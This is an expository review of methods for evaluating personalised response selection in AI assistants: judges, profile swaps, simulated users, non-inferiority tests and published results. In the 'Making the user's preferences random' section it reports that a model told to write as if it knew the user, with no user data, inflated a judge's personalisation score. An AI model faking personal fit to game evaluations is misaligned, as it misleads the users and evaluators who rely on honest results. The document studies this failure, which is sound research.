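Two variants of the swap are useful, one with a meaningless profile and one with every fact in the profile reversed. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to a large Chinese AI assistant. The model's user profiles record seven facts, such as age group, education and how often the user presses "like" or "dislike". A meaningless profile changed the model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts changed it by 7.3. So the model was reacting to the profile's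 content, not just to the presence of extra text.

### Who can judge personal fit?

Users are the best judges of personal fit, but their choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons made the same choice only 68% of the time, which is what we'd expect if each choice matched their settled preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Such noise pulls win rates towards 50%. At this noise level, an answer that suits users better in 70% of comparisons would win only 62% of them.

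Asking users is also slow and expensive, so most studies use a substitute. The table shows how often several substitutes agreed with real users, where guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | What the judge had to predict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people, with the profile | Survey answers | 63% |
| GPT-4, with the profile | The same survey answers | 62% |
| GPT-4, with the profile | PRISM users' choices | 73% |
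| 18 language models, no profile | Assistant users' choices | 55–65% |
| Trained reward model, no profile | The same assistant users' choices | 77% |
| Trained reward model, with the profile | The same assistant users' choices | 82% |
| Human annotators, apparently without the profile | The same assistant users' choices | 83% |

The first three rows come from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), and the others from Hong and colleagues. Other people are not a safe replacement for the user, since two annotators who read the same profile agreed on the survey questions only about 60% of the time.

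The 83% in the last row is probably too high. The pairs had already passed human review, which may have removed some that outsiders find hard. For some pairs, the users' "choice" also rests on the assumption that someone who asked for a second answer preferred it to the first. The trained reward model had the advantage of learning from the same kind of data.

GPT-4's 73% accuracy on PRISM is weak evidence of how well it can judge for an individual. In a second run, Dong, Hu and Collier told GPT-4 only the user's religion, and its accuracy, calculated from their published counts, was still 73%. Many PRISM pairs contain one response that nearly everyone would prefer. On the survey questions, where quality doesn't help predict the user's choice, the full profile raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

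Dong, Hu and Collier suggest trusting GPT-4 only when it reports high certainty. On the 120 PRISM pairs where it did, it was right 91% of the time. But it was nearly as accurate (88%) on the pairs where it reported high certainty when given only the user's religion. Keeping only high-certainty pairs would probably remove those where users' tastes differ, which are the pairs the test is meant to examine.

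Newer language models haven't solved the problem. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and adding the profile helped 17 of them, mostly on pairs that differed in style. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four language-model judges on researchers' reactions to a personalised tool that writes research reports. Even with data about each researcher and six examples, the judges predicted satisfaction no better than always giving the more common answer.

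Language models used as judges can reward answers for looking personal. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three annotators and five language models to compare personalised answers with generic ones. All five models rated the personalised answers higher than the annotators did. Several also favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), which made almost no difference to the annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead marked such answers down.

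The models that mentioned users' attributes most often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions most when acting as judges. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five models, but it is a reason to choose a judge from a different family than the model that writes the drafts.

The best judge's ratings correlated at about 0.37 with the human ratings, and the three annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other. If the comparison used the annotators' average rating, a judge that perfectly tracked their shared opinion would have reached about 0.77, so their disagreement would explain only part of the best judge's shortfall from a perfect correlation. The annotators were also rating answers meant for someone else.

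*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges notice when an answer uses information about the user too much or too little. On a shared set of 100 scenarios, both human annotators caught 94.4% of the answers that used it too little, and the best language model caught 63.9%. The language models often called these answers too personal.

The judges' error rates also differ enough to change a study's conclusion. Kimi K2.5 detected 66.5% of errors but wrongly flagged 24.6% of good answers, while Qwen3-32B detected 32.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. If one in ten answers had an error, Kimi K2.5 would flag 29% of all answers and Qwen3-32B would flag 5%.

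Ma and colleagues report 97.5% agreement between judge and annotators, but both had the user's criteria in writing. That is an easier task than working out Tom's criteria from his profile, so the result doesn't show that the judge could do the harder one.

A language model can still be a useful judge for comparing many versions of a system cheaply. The developer should first collect a few hundred choices that real users made between the product's drafts, and measure how often the judge agrees with them. Repeating this with the users' profiles swapped is also useful, because a judge that agrees just as often when given the wrong profile is measuring general quality rather than personal fit.

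### Simulated users and the user's own text

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, avoid asking anyone by building users out of reward models. They take ten public reward models and give each simulated user a set of weights that add up to one. User i's score for a response is

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 × RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 × RM_10(x, y)

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so there are in effect ten types of user. When α is large, users have similar weights and therefore similar preferences. The dataset has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models of 2024. Zollo and colleagues simulate 1,000 users at a time.

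These users disagree with each other much more than users simulated from written personas do. The most popular response won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for the personas. These users can also easily score every draft in every pool, so a developer can calculate the headroom directly and see how much of it each reward model captures.

Simulated users can disagree a lot and still be unrealistic, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that they behave like people. They never contradict themselves, and they inherit the ten reward models' biases, such as higher scores for bold text. Their preferences are also weighted sums of fixed scores, which is the form the reward-features design assumes, so testing on them gives that design an unfair advantage. Many selectors also start from public reward models, so the selector may be one of the ten. The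 selector and the judge would then share errors, which would inflate the result as in a self-judged win rate.

Similarity to the user's own writing needs no judge, and it suits tasks where the system writes on the user's behalf, such as titles and emails. It is a poor measure for an assistant, because a user may type one short, careless line and want three careful paragraphs back. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, object to several existing benchmarks because people read an assistant's responses and don't write them, so there are no user-written responses to compare with.

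### Judging general helpfulness without the profile

The judge of general helpfulness should not see the user's profile. A judge who knows that Mara hates caveats may forgive an answer that leaves out the doctor's warning, which is the kind of failure this half of the test is meant to detect.

Hong and colleagues measured how much seeing a user's profile can change a judge's preference between assistant responses written with and without that profile. A judge without the profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the judge had the profile too, this fell to 54.8% for the same responses. Giving the judge a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of the shift, so about 4.4 of the 7.7 points came from the match between profile and user, and the other 3.3 from giving the judge any profile at all.

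A judge that doesn't see the profile still has tastes of its own. If it likes long answers, it will mark Mara's five-line plan down for being short, and the test will count a difference in taste as a loss of helpfulness. The judge therefore needs a checklist limited to the binding criteria: accuracy, relevance and essential safety information. For knee pain, a physiotherapist with this checklist would be a better judge than a language model.

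The judge also shouldn't know which arm produced which answer. If the profile was in the prompt, an answer can reveal its arm by opening with a phrase like "Since you prefer short plans". With language-model judges, the order of the two answers affects the verdict. In Hong and colleagues' pilot, reversing the order changed 9.3% of verdicts. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias.

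### Making the user's preferences random

Spohn and colleagues show that a judge of personal fit can easily give misleading ratings. They told a language model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. A judge without a profile raised its rating for personalisation from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. Even when the judge had a persona to check against, its rating rose from 0.81 to 1.78. The judge's rating of overall quality fell.

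Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), from May 2026, makes such tricks worthless. It describes simulated users by how they write (enthusiastic, anxious, tech-savvy and so on) and responses by style (persuasive, casual, elaborate and so on), with ten traits of each kind. A random table C links the two:

preferences of user u = C × (traits of user u)

The reward for a response is the sum, over the ten styles, of the user's preference for each style times the judge's rating of how strongly the response shows it. The personalisation method has no access to C, which changes from run to run.

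Suppose Tom writes enthusiastically, and one answer scores 8 for persuasiveness while another scores 3. Enthusiastic users like persuasive answers in half of all possible tables, where the first answer wins, and dislike them in the other half, where the second wins. So if neither answer depends on anything Tom wrote, each wins half the time on average. Spohn and colleagues prove this for any two methods that ignore the user, provided that C is independent of the users and responses, every set of preferences is as likely as its opposite, and ties count as half a win.

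The proof holds however biased the judge is. A judge that always overrates persuasiveness helps an answer in half of the tables and hurts it in the other half. Stereotypes don't help either, because enthusiastic users are as likely to want dry answers as lively ones. A win rate reliably above 50% has to come from learning what users with Tom's traits want and recognising those traits in his messages. The profile swap works similarly for real users, by breaking the link between the person and the profile.

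The 50% is an average over many tables, but Spohn and colleagues used ten. Their best method won 1.79 comparisons for each one it lost, or 64% of comparisons excluding ties. Telling the language model the user's strongest preference raised that share to 74%.

APM has important limits as a test for choosing a reward model. Its users are synthetic, and their preferences concern only style. Each random table also requires new training, so a reward model that has learned what real people like would score about 50%. APM can therefore test whether a *method* can learn about users, but not whether a finished reward model suits Tom. The guarantee also covers only personal fit.

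Spohn and colleagues report general ability in separate columns, which show losses that can't be seen in the win rates. With their best method, accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 81.0% to 70.5%. On a test of age stereotypes it fell from 92.9% to 78.8%, so the error rate tripled. They describe the differences as "generally small".

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove "no loss"

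Suppose a judge without the profile compares the personal and shared picks for 100 questions, and the personal pick wins 44 times. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from 34% to 54%, which includes 50%, so the difference isn't significant. A paper would still be unjustified in reporting that personalisation did not reduce helpfulness, because the interval also includes 35%, which would be a serious loss.

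A small test will often miss a real difference. If the true win rate is 45%, a test with 100 comparisons will find no significant difference about 83% of the time. Treating that result as success rewards developers for collecting less data. In one of Hong and colleagues' checks, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on 258 pairs (p = 0.34). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +2.4 points, so the check can't rule out a loss of several points.

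In a non-inferiority test, the developer first chooses a margin, the smallest loss that would matter. The test then assumes that personal selection causes a loss at least that large unless the data rule it out. With a margin of 5 points, the starting assumption is a true win rate of 45% or lower, and personal selection passes only if the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval is above 45%.

To have an 80% chance of passing when the true win rate is 50%, the test needs

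(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 620 comparisons

where 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if each user contributes several. The same profile influences all ten of Mara's answers, so if her reward model overrates plans without warnings, it will probably do so more than once. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same user, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,175 comparisons from 118 users. With 100 questions per user it would take about 6,700 comparisons, so it is much better to recruit more users than to ask each of them more questions.

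Even 1,175 comparisons may be too few. If personal selection is slightly worse, with a true win rate of 48%, the test needs about 3,260 comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing. The developer also wants to show that personal fit improved. If the two tests are independent and each has 80% power, the chance of passing both is 64%.

A five-point margin is convenient but can be too generous. Suppose shared best-of-16 beats a random pick 54% of the time. A random pick then wins 46% of the time against shared selection, which is within the margin, so personal selection could lose the whole benefit of shared selection and still count as "no worse". The random-pick arm shows when this is a danger. Even if shared selection wins 60% of the time against a random pick, a five-point margin still allows a large loss, about half the gain.

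A careless judge also makes the test easier to pass. If the judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time, a true win rate of 42% appears as 45.2%. Noise makes most tests harder for the developer to pass, but here it makes the loss look smaller. The report should therefore include how often the judge agrees with a second one.

Questions where both reward models pick the same draft should be included in the win rate, as half a win each. But if 40% of picks are identical, an overall win rate of 45% means that personal selection wins only 42% of the comparisons where the picks differ. Both figures are worth reporting.

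### A specimen report

A pooled result also depends on the mix of users. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the response written with the profile won 62.8% of the time for users who often give feedback, mostly a mix of likes and dislikes, but 38.1% for those who give little. The pooled figure was 45.2%, and giving every group equal weight raised it to 49.9%. The weighting alone changed the result by nearly 5 points, as much as the whole margin in the example above, so the developer should fix the groups and their weights before seeing any results.

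The table below is an example report with **invented numbers**, covering 120 users with ten questions each. Percentages are win rates against shared best-of-16, with 90% intervals that account for correlation within users. The lower end of each interval is the one-sided 95% limit used in the non-inferiority test. Users judged personal fit, and a judge with a checklist but no user profile judged general helpfulness. The worst-served group is the 30 users with fewer than five past choices, and its intervals are about twice as wide as those for all users.

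| Arm | Pool source | n | Personal fit | General helpfulness | Personal fit, worst-served group | Safety failures in 1,200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | Question only | 1 | 41% (38–44) | 39% (36–42) | 40% | 11 |
| Random pick | Question only | 16 | 40% (37–43) | 38% (35–41) | 39% | 12 |
| Shared best-of-16 | Question only | 16 | 50% (reference) | 50% (reference) | 50% | 6 |
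| Personal best-of-16 | Question only | 16 | 58% (55–61) | 46% (43–49) | 43% | 17 |
| Profile swap | Question only | 16 | 51% (48–54) | 46% (43–49) | 42% | 16 |
| Profile in the prompt | Question and profile | 1 | 52% (49–55) | 40% (37–43) | 45% | 15 |

Personal selection improves personal fit. With a swapped profile the win rate is 51%, so nearly all of the gain comes from using the user's own profile. Personal selection also beats putting the profile in the prompt, although comparing the two directly would be more convincing than comparing each with shared selection.

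Personal selection fails the non-inferiority test on general helpfulness because the interval extends below 45%. The whole interval is also below 50%, which is evidence of a real loss and not just too little data. Personal selection still seems better than a single sample, so a team that used a single sample as its baseline could truthfully report an improvement.

Swapping the profiles can't show why helpfulness fell, because following Mara's wishes may reduce helpfulness as much as following Tom's. Selecting again with an empty profile would be more informative. If helpfulness were still lower, the reason would be that the reward model is worse at judging quality.

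If the report had averaged the two win rates, personal selection would have scored (58 + 46) / 2 = 52%, apparently a small improvement on shared selection. That average would not show the loss of helpfulness, the near tripling of safety failures, or that users with few past choices would be better off without personalisation. The additional safety failures barely change even the separate helpfulness win rate, since 11 more bad answers in 1,200 lower it by less than one point. The report should therefore give safety failures their own column, and the developer should read every one.

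The two win rates also don't show how often users gave up helpfulness for fit. Personal selection won on fit for 58% of questions and lost on helpfulness for 54%, so the share where it won on fit but lost on helpfulness could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The developer can count these questions without collecting new verdicts, because every question already has both.

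## What published tests have found

Few published tests of user-conditioned best-of-n measure general quality separately from personal fit. The two closest are a study in which a personal reward model selects responses for training and a student thesis in which personal scorers select the final answer. Other studies mainly measure personal fit or put the user's profile in the prompt. Those that use the prompt help show what losses selection might avoid.

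### Selecting responses to train on

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model summarised each user's past conversations as a persona. Training then worked as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes 64 responses to a user's request, with the persona in its prompt.
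2. Athene-RM-8B, a general reward model, scores the responses with the persona in its input.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on these pairs.

To find out what the persona adds to the scores, they trained a second version on the same prompts with scores that ignored it. The judge was OpenAI's o3, which compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones in the last five conversations of 100 users. It gave one verdict on which response better matched the user's persona, and another on which followed the request more faithfully and had better content. The table gives win rates against ChatGPT:

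| Model | Personalisation | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2% | 30.6% |
| Before training, persona in the prompt | 39.8% | 29.2% |
| Trained with shared scores | 52.7% | 43.3% |
| Trained with shared scores, persona in the prompt | 54.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained with personal scores | 61.0% | 46.8% |
| Trained with personal scores, persona in the prompt | 62.3% | 44.7% |

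Personal scores beat shared scores by 8.3 points on personalisation and 3.5 points on instruction-following. If this held for best-of-n sampling, choosing responses by personal scores would not sacrifice general helpfulness, even compared with choosing them by shared scores.

The lead on instruction-following is uncertain, though. If the test conversations had WildChat's average length of about 2.5 turns, each win rate is based on about 1,270 comparisons. The 3.5-point lead is then about 1.8 standard errors, assuming the comparisons are independent. The lead shrinks to 1.9 points when the prompt includes the persona.

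Longer answers may explain some of the advantage of training with personal scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test without user information, the model trained with personal scores won 83.4% of comparisons, and the one trained with shared scores won 73.3%. After a correction for length, the win rates were nearly equal, at 77.9% and 77.0%. On Arena-Hard, another general test, the two models scored 64.3 and 64.4. These results show no sign that personal scores reduced general quality and little sign that they improved it.

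The gain in personalisation may also come largely from preferences that most users share. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious tone, 77.1% a clear structure and 59.8% expert-level answers. A reward model given almost any user's persona would therefore learn to favour serious, structured, expert answers. A profile swap would show how much of the 8.3 points depends on having the right persona, but Jin and colleagues' main experiments don't include one.

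It is also unclear how well o3's verdicts reflect what users want. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues trained three small reward models directly on human ratings of personalised answers. The models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, roughly the same as the stronger language-model judges' scores.

Jin and colleagues asked ten people to judge 50 responses each, and the judges preferred the model trained with personal scores to the untrained one 74.0% of the time. But the judges gave only a single overall verdict, on behalf of other people. The reported comparison is also with the untrained model, so it can't show what the persona contributed.

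Jin and colleagues' most consistent result was that adding the persona to the prompt raised personalisation, by 1.3 to 7.9 points, but lowered instruction-following, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. This happened in all five models they tested both with and without the persona in the prompt, including two trained on rewritten responses. Using the persona to score responses didn't lower instruction-following.

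Jin and colleagues evaluated the trained model rather than the top response in each pool, and training can change the answers more than selection can. The model learns from the worst response in each pool as well as the best, and later pools come from the partly trained model. A variant that only imitated the top responses, which is closer to best-of-n, did worse than training on pairs. Selecting a response at answer time would therefore probably bring a smaller gain.

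Scoring errors would also affect training and best-of-n differently. Training averages over many pools, so one badly scored response has little effect, whereas best-of-n shows that response to the user if it ranks first. A systematic error, such as a preference for length, affects both. Evaluating the top responses directly would resolve much of this uncertainty without further training.

### Choosing among eight drafts by toxicity

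*Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026) is a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft. It tests whether personal selection at the time of answering follows people's differing views of what counts as toxic or only moves everyone towards safer answers.

The profiles come from PRISM. Each has six numbers, for general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Each number is the average toxicity of the responses the participant rated, with more weight on responses they disliked. Slanina converts the numbers to percentiles and treats a high percentile as a sign of sensitivity. She acknowledges that the numbers depend mostly on how much toxic content the participant happened to see.

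An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight drafts for each of 200 prompts, and Slanina repeated this with four random seeds, which gives 800 pools. She compared four scorers. Two were language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the profile and ranked the drafts. The other two were simple formulas that used toxicity scores from Detoxify, a small classifier. The simpler formula picks the draft with the lowest value of

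w_1 × |x_1 − t_1| + … + w_6 × |x_6 − t_6|

where x_k is the draft's toxicity on dimension k, the target t_k is 100 minus the user's percentile, and the weight w_k is proportional to that percentile. The second formula also allows for the fact that insults, profanity and general toxicity tend to rise together.

A user at the 90th percentile for insults gets a target of 10 and a large weight on insults. But a user at the 10th percentile on all six dimensions gets a target of 90 on each, with equal weights, so the simple formula scores a toxic draft highest. This user may tolerate insults without wanting them, or may just have seen very few.

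To measure personal fit, Slanina compared the selected draft with the response that the participant had preferred in PRISM. The error is the average difference between their toxicity scores on the six dimensions, as measured by a separate classifier, Perspective. The table shows it multiplied by 1,000:

| Profile used for selection | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simple formula | Second formula |
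|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 14.2 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| The average of all users | 14.4 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| Other users' (average of many swaps) | – | – | 14.4 | 15.2 |

A single unselected response had an error of 19.8 and a random pick from the pool had 18.9, while the best possible pick would have had 5.5. All four scorers had errors 23% to 28% lower than the single response, and the simple formula achieved about a third of the possible improvement. As the pool grew from two to eight drafts, the best possible error fell steeply but the scorers' errors stayed flat.

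By this measure, hardly any of the gain comes from matching the profile to the user. Giving everyone the average profile produced the lowest error in the table. With the second formula, other users' profiles did just as well as the user's own. Slanina counts this formula as evidence for personalisation because a user's own profile beat the average one by 2.3, but the average profile seems to work badly with that formula for a reason unrelated to personal fit.

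Slanina still concludes that the selection is "genuinely personalised" and that average error is too coarse to detect it. She bases this on two other measures. The first is whether toxicity fell most on the dimensions where the user's profile was highest. The median correlation was between 0.43 and 0.51 with the user's own profile and about 0.2 with other users' profiles.

The second measure is how often the selected draft is more toxic than the response the user preferred, on the dimensions where that user is more sensitive than most. With the simple formula, this happened 41.2% of the time with the user's own profile, 42.8% with the average profile and 44.5% with other users' profiles. The difference between the user's own profile and other users' profiles was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). It was weaker for the second formula (p = 0.07) and absent for the language models.

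These results show that the selection follows the profile, but not that users would prefer the result, because both measures use the profile to decide which dimensions matter. A scorer given Mara's profile will lower toxicity most on her high dimensions, so it will do well on both measures even if the profile misrepresents her. Average error avoids this circularity because it depends only on the response she preferred.

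All four scorers also tended to pick drafts that were less toxic than the response the participant had preferred. One participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour. The participant preferred a direct answer with a toxicity score of 0.24, but the simple formula picked a vague one that scored 0.02. This is a worse result for a reader who wants frank answers, and a measure that counts only excess toxicity can't detect it.

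For general quality, Slanina used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and attached a random participant's profile to each:

| Selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One response, always taking the likeliest word | 65.3% |
| Random pick from eight drafts | 58.4% |
| Simple formula | 56.8% |
| Second formula | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% |
| Best possible pick | 89.5% |

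Drafts picked by the formulas scored about 9 points lower than the single response, and drafts picked at random scored 7 points lower. Most of the loss therefore came from drawing the drafts at a temperature of 0.8, and the remaining difference of about 2 points isn't significant.

No arm used a shared reward model to select for helpfulness, so the comparison needed to test the shared-selection reading is missing, and it might have shown a large gap. Slanina told the two language models to rank only by toxicity, but they also favoured correct answers, and Claude scored 11 points higher than the simple formula on the same drafts. For example, the drafts answering how many stars are on the American flag hardly differed in toxicity. The simple formula picked 51, the second formula picked 13, and both language models picked 50.

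The other drawbacks were small. Refusals stayed around 1%, ranging from 0.9% to 1.6% depending on the scorer. Median perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds the text, rose from 6.4 to between 7.2 and 7.7. Some of this rise probably also comes from the higher temperature. The language models occasionally picked a garbled draft. Each call to them took about 30 seconds and cost two to three cents, while the formulas ran in under a second for free.

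### Tests that measure mainly personal fit

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, tested larger pools, with 30 drafts per request. They gave a small language model examples of the user's past writing in the prompt and measured how much its drafts overlapped with what the user actually wrote. The tasks were writing headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts. They trained one reward model on all users' data and others on a single user's data each.

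Neither pooled nor individual reward models worked reliably. On paper titles, the pooled model did no better than a random pick because its scores correlated negatively with the overlap for 46% of requests. On product reviews, the individual models did worse than the pooled one, even though their scores correlated slightly better with the overlap on average (0.43 against 0.40). For a quarter of users, the individual model gave nearly every draft the same score.

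Zhang and He combine the two failures in a formula for the average gain from selection:

(1 − α) × [(1 − β) × ρ₊ − β × |ρ₋|] × (gain of a perfect selector)

Here α is the share of users whose reward model is nearly useless, with a correlation below 0.1, and β is the share of requests with a negative correlation. The average correlation is ρ₋ for those requests and ρ₊ for the others. If α is zero, β is 0.46, ρ₊ is 0.3 and ρ₋ is −0.3, the term in brackets is 0.54 × 0.3 − 0.46 × 0.3 = 0.024, so selection captures only 2.4% of the possible gain.

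Their remedy is a reward model for each user that predicts both a score and its uncertainty. During training, examples that are hard for the model to predict count for less, so they distort it less. With 30 drafts, this version captured 51% to 84% of the headroom, depending on the task, and it was the only one that kept improving on all five tasks as the number of drafts grew.

The main comparison doesn't include a pooled model trained in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from personalisation rather than better training. For each task, the users were the 20 or 30 with the longest histories. Zhang and He drew the drafts at temperatures of 1.5 and 1.7, so a random draft is probably worse than what a product would normally show. Their main results measure resemblance to the user's text, not the quality of the review or abstract.

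The same is true of Ma and colleagues' nine-dataset study of personal rankers. The best-of-16 test in Ma and colleagues' *Personalized RewardBench* judged drafts only against the user's rubric. Dong and colleagues measured general judgement separately, but on prepared pairs rather than selected answers. *PrefReward* (2026) describes another form of best-of-n that also rewards only similarity to the user. It picks the draft whose estimated mix of preferences is closest to the user's average by KL divergence.

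*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that asks the user about the current candidates instead of relying on a stored profile. It shows the user two candidates at a time from a pool of 20 or 40 and uses each choice to rule out possible preferences. It aims to find the candidate the user is most likely to prefer to a default response, so general quality counts only as far as the user notices it.

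UserAlign treats every choice as error-free to keep the number of questions low. If each choice had an 80% chance of matching the user's settled preference, all five choices would match only 33% of the time. Choices between very different candidates are probably more reliable, but a single mistake can rule out the user's true preference.

In the test of PReF, the users themselves judged the answers, and they are the best judges of personal fit. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices and was tested on the other 15, and the volunteers didn't know about the switch. They preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%), which is a clear preference of uncertain size. The volunteers recorded only which answer they preferred, so the result can't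 separate personal fit from general helpfulness. PReF also rewrote answers for the user instead of selecting one from a fixed pool.

### Losses from putting the profile in the prompt

Hong and colleagues' *UXBench Pro* gave seven AI assistants 1,000 requests, each with and without the user's profile in the prompt. On average, the answers written with a profile won only 45.2% of comparisons when the judge, the paper's own reward model, was given the profile, and only 37.5% when it wasn't. The second figure is closer to a measure of general quality, but it reflects what most users like rather than how accurate the answers are.

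When the judge saw the profile, the results depended heavily on the kind of user:

| How the user gives feedback | Win rate of answers written with the profile |
|---|---|
| Expressive (often, both likes and dislikes) | 62.8% |
| Critical (mostly dislikes) | 61.3% |
| Lenient (mostly likes) | 43.9% |
| Silent (none) | 39.5% |
| Light (little) | 38.1% |

Silent and light users made up 65.6% of the test, which is why the overall figure is below half. Their profiles may contain less useful information. When Hong and colleagues scrambled the profiles, they found that a real match between profile and user explained 66% of the profile's effect on the judge for expressive users, but only 34% for silent ones.

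Shorter answers are a likely cause of the losses. Six of the seven assistants systematically shortened their answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened more also lost more often (r = 0.96, though from only seven assistants). GPT-5.5, which did not systematically shorten its answers, was the only assistant whose answers with a profile won in all five groups of users. The profile also helped less when the conversation already showed what the user wanted. The win rate was 50.2% for the first message and 39.6% after four or more turns.

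Selection could avoid the general shortening. If the language model writes the drafts without the profile, they have their usual lengths, and the reward model can pick a short one for Mara and a long one for Tom. For silent users, the system can use the shared score without generating new drafts.

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) measured personal fit and correctness separately. They took ten tests with known answers, from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and paired them with simulated users who had preferences about things such as jargon, analogies and empathy. Each of 21 language models answered in three ways: without user information, after asking the user up to five questions, and with the user's full preferences in its prompt. A language model judged how well each answer met the preferences, using a rubric for each preference.

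Asking the user questions led to a worse fit than a generic answer in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test. The paper reports this as its headline figure, 29.0% of "personalization attempts", but each combination's result is an average over about 1,000 attempts, so the share of individual answers that got worse could be quite different. Five of the 21 models never did worse than the generic answer on any test. One reason for the failures is that the models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit the user better.

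The losses in correctness are more relevant to general helpfulness. Average accuracy was 65.2% without user information, 61.8% with the preferences in the prompt and 60.1% after asking questions. More than half of the loss occurred even when the model didn't have to ask anything. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 12.1%, and rose by 5.4% on a test of common sense.

On AIME, 16 of the 21 models met the user's preferences better when they asked questions first than when they gave a generic answer. Judged on personal fit alone, this result would look like a success, but accuracy fell more on AIME than on any other test.

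All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the losses may be smaller with newer models. The preferences are also artificial. A language model labelled which ones were relevant to each problem, and in a small check its labels apparently matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a narrow set of ways to solve mathematical problems and make mistakes when a user's preferences require a different one. Generating the pool of candidate answers without the preferences would avoid this problem. If the personal score were unrelated to correctness, the selected answers would be as accurate as a generic answer, at 65.2% on average. However, the pool might not contain an answer that suits the user, since the generic answers in this test often fitted poorly too.

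Personal selection can't avoid losing accuracy if the kind of answer the user prefers is wrong more often. Suppose 12 of 16 drafts solve a problem with calculus and are right 80% of the time, while the other four avoid calculus and are right 40% of the time. A random pick is right 70% of the time. For a user who doesn't know calculus, personal selection picks one of the four, and accuracy falls to 40%. If the four drafts' errors were independent, a perfect check for correctness would find a right answer among them 87% of the time, whereas a single answer written to the user's preferences leaves no other drafts to choose from.

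### The tests compared

The last column lists what the main comparison would need in order to show the effect of personal selection on both goals.

| Test | Use of the profile | Judge | Personal fit | General quality | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Scores 64 responses for training | o3 | 61.0%, against 52.7% with shared scores | Instruction-following 46.8%, against 43.3% with shared scores | Profile swap, evaluation of the selected responses |
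| Slanina | Selects one of 8 drafts | Toxicity classifier, answer key | Error 23–28% lower than for a single response, but no lower than with other users' profiles where tested | MMLU 56–68%, against 65% for a single response and 58% for a random pick | Shared selection for helpfulness, users' own verdicts |
| Zhang and He | Selects one of 30 drafts | Overlap with the user's text | 51–84% of the headroom | Not in the main results | Pooled model trained the same way |
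| Shenfeld and colleagues | Rewrites the answer | 28 users | 67% against GPT-4o | Not separated from fit | Selection from a fixed pool, separate judge of quality |
| Hong and colleagues | In the prompt | Reward model with and without the profile | 45.2% against answers without the profile | 37.5% by the judge without the profile | Selection, check of accuracy |
| Li and colleagues (*PrefDisco*) | In the prompt, or learned by asking | Language model with rubrics, answer key | Worse than generic in 61 of 210 combinations | Accuracy 61.8% with preferences given and 60.1% after asking, against 65.2% without | Selection, real users |
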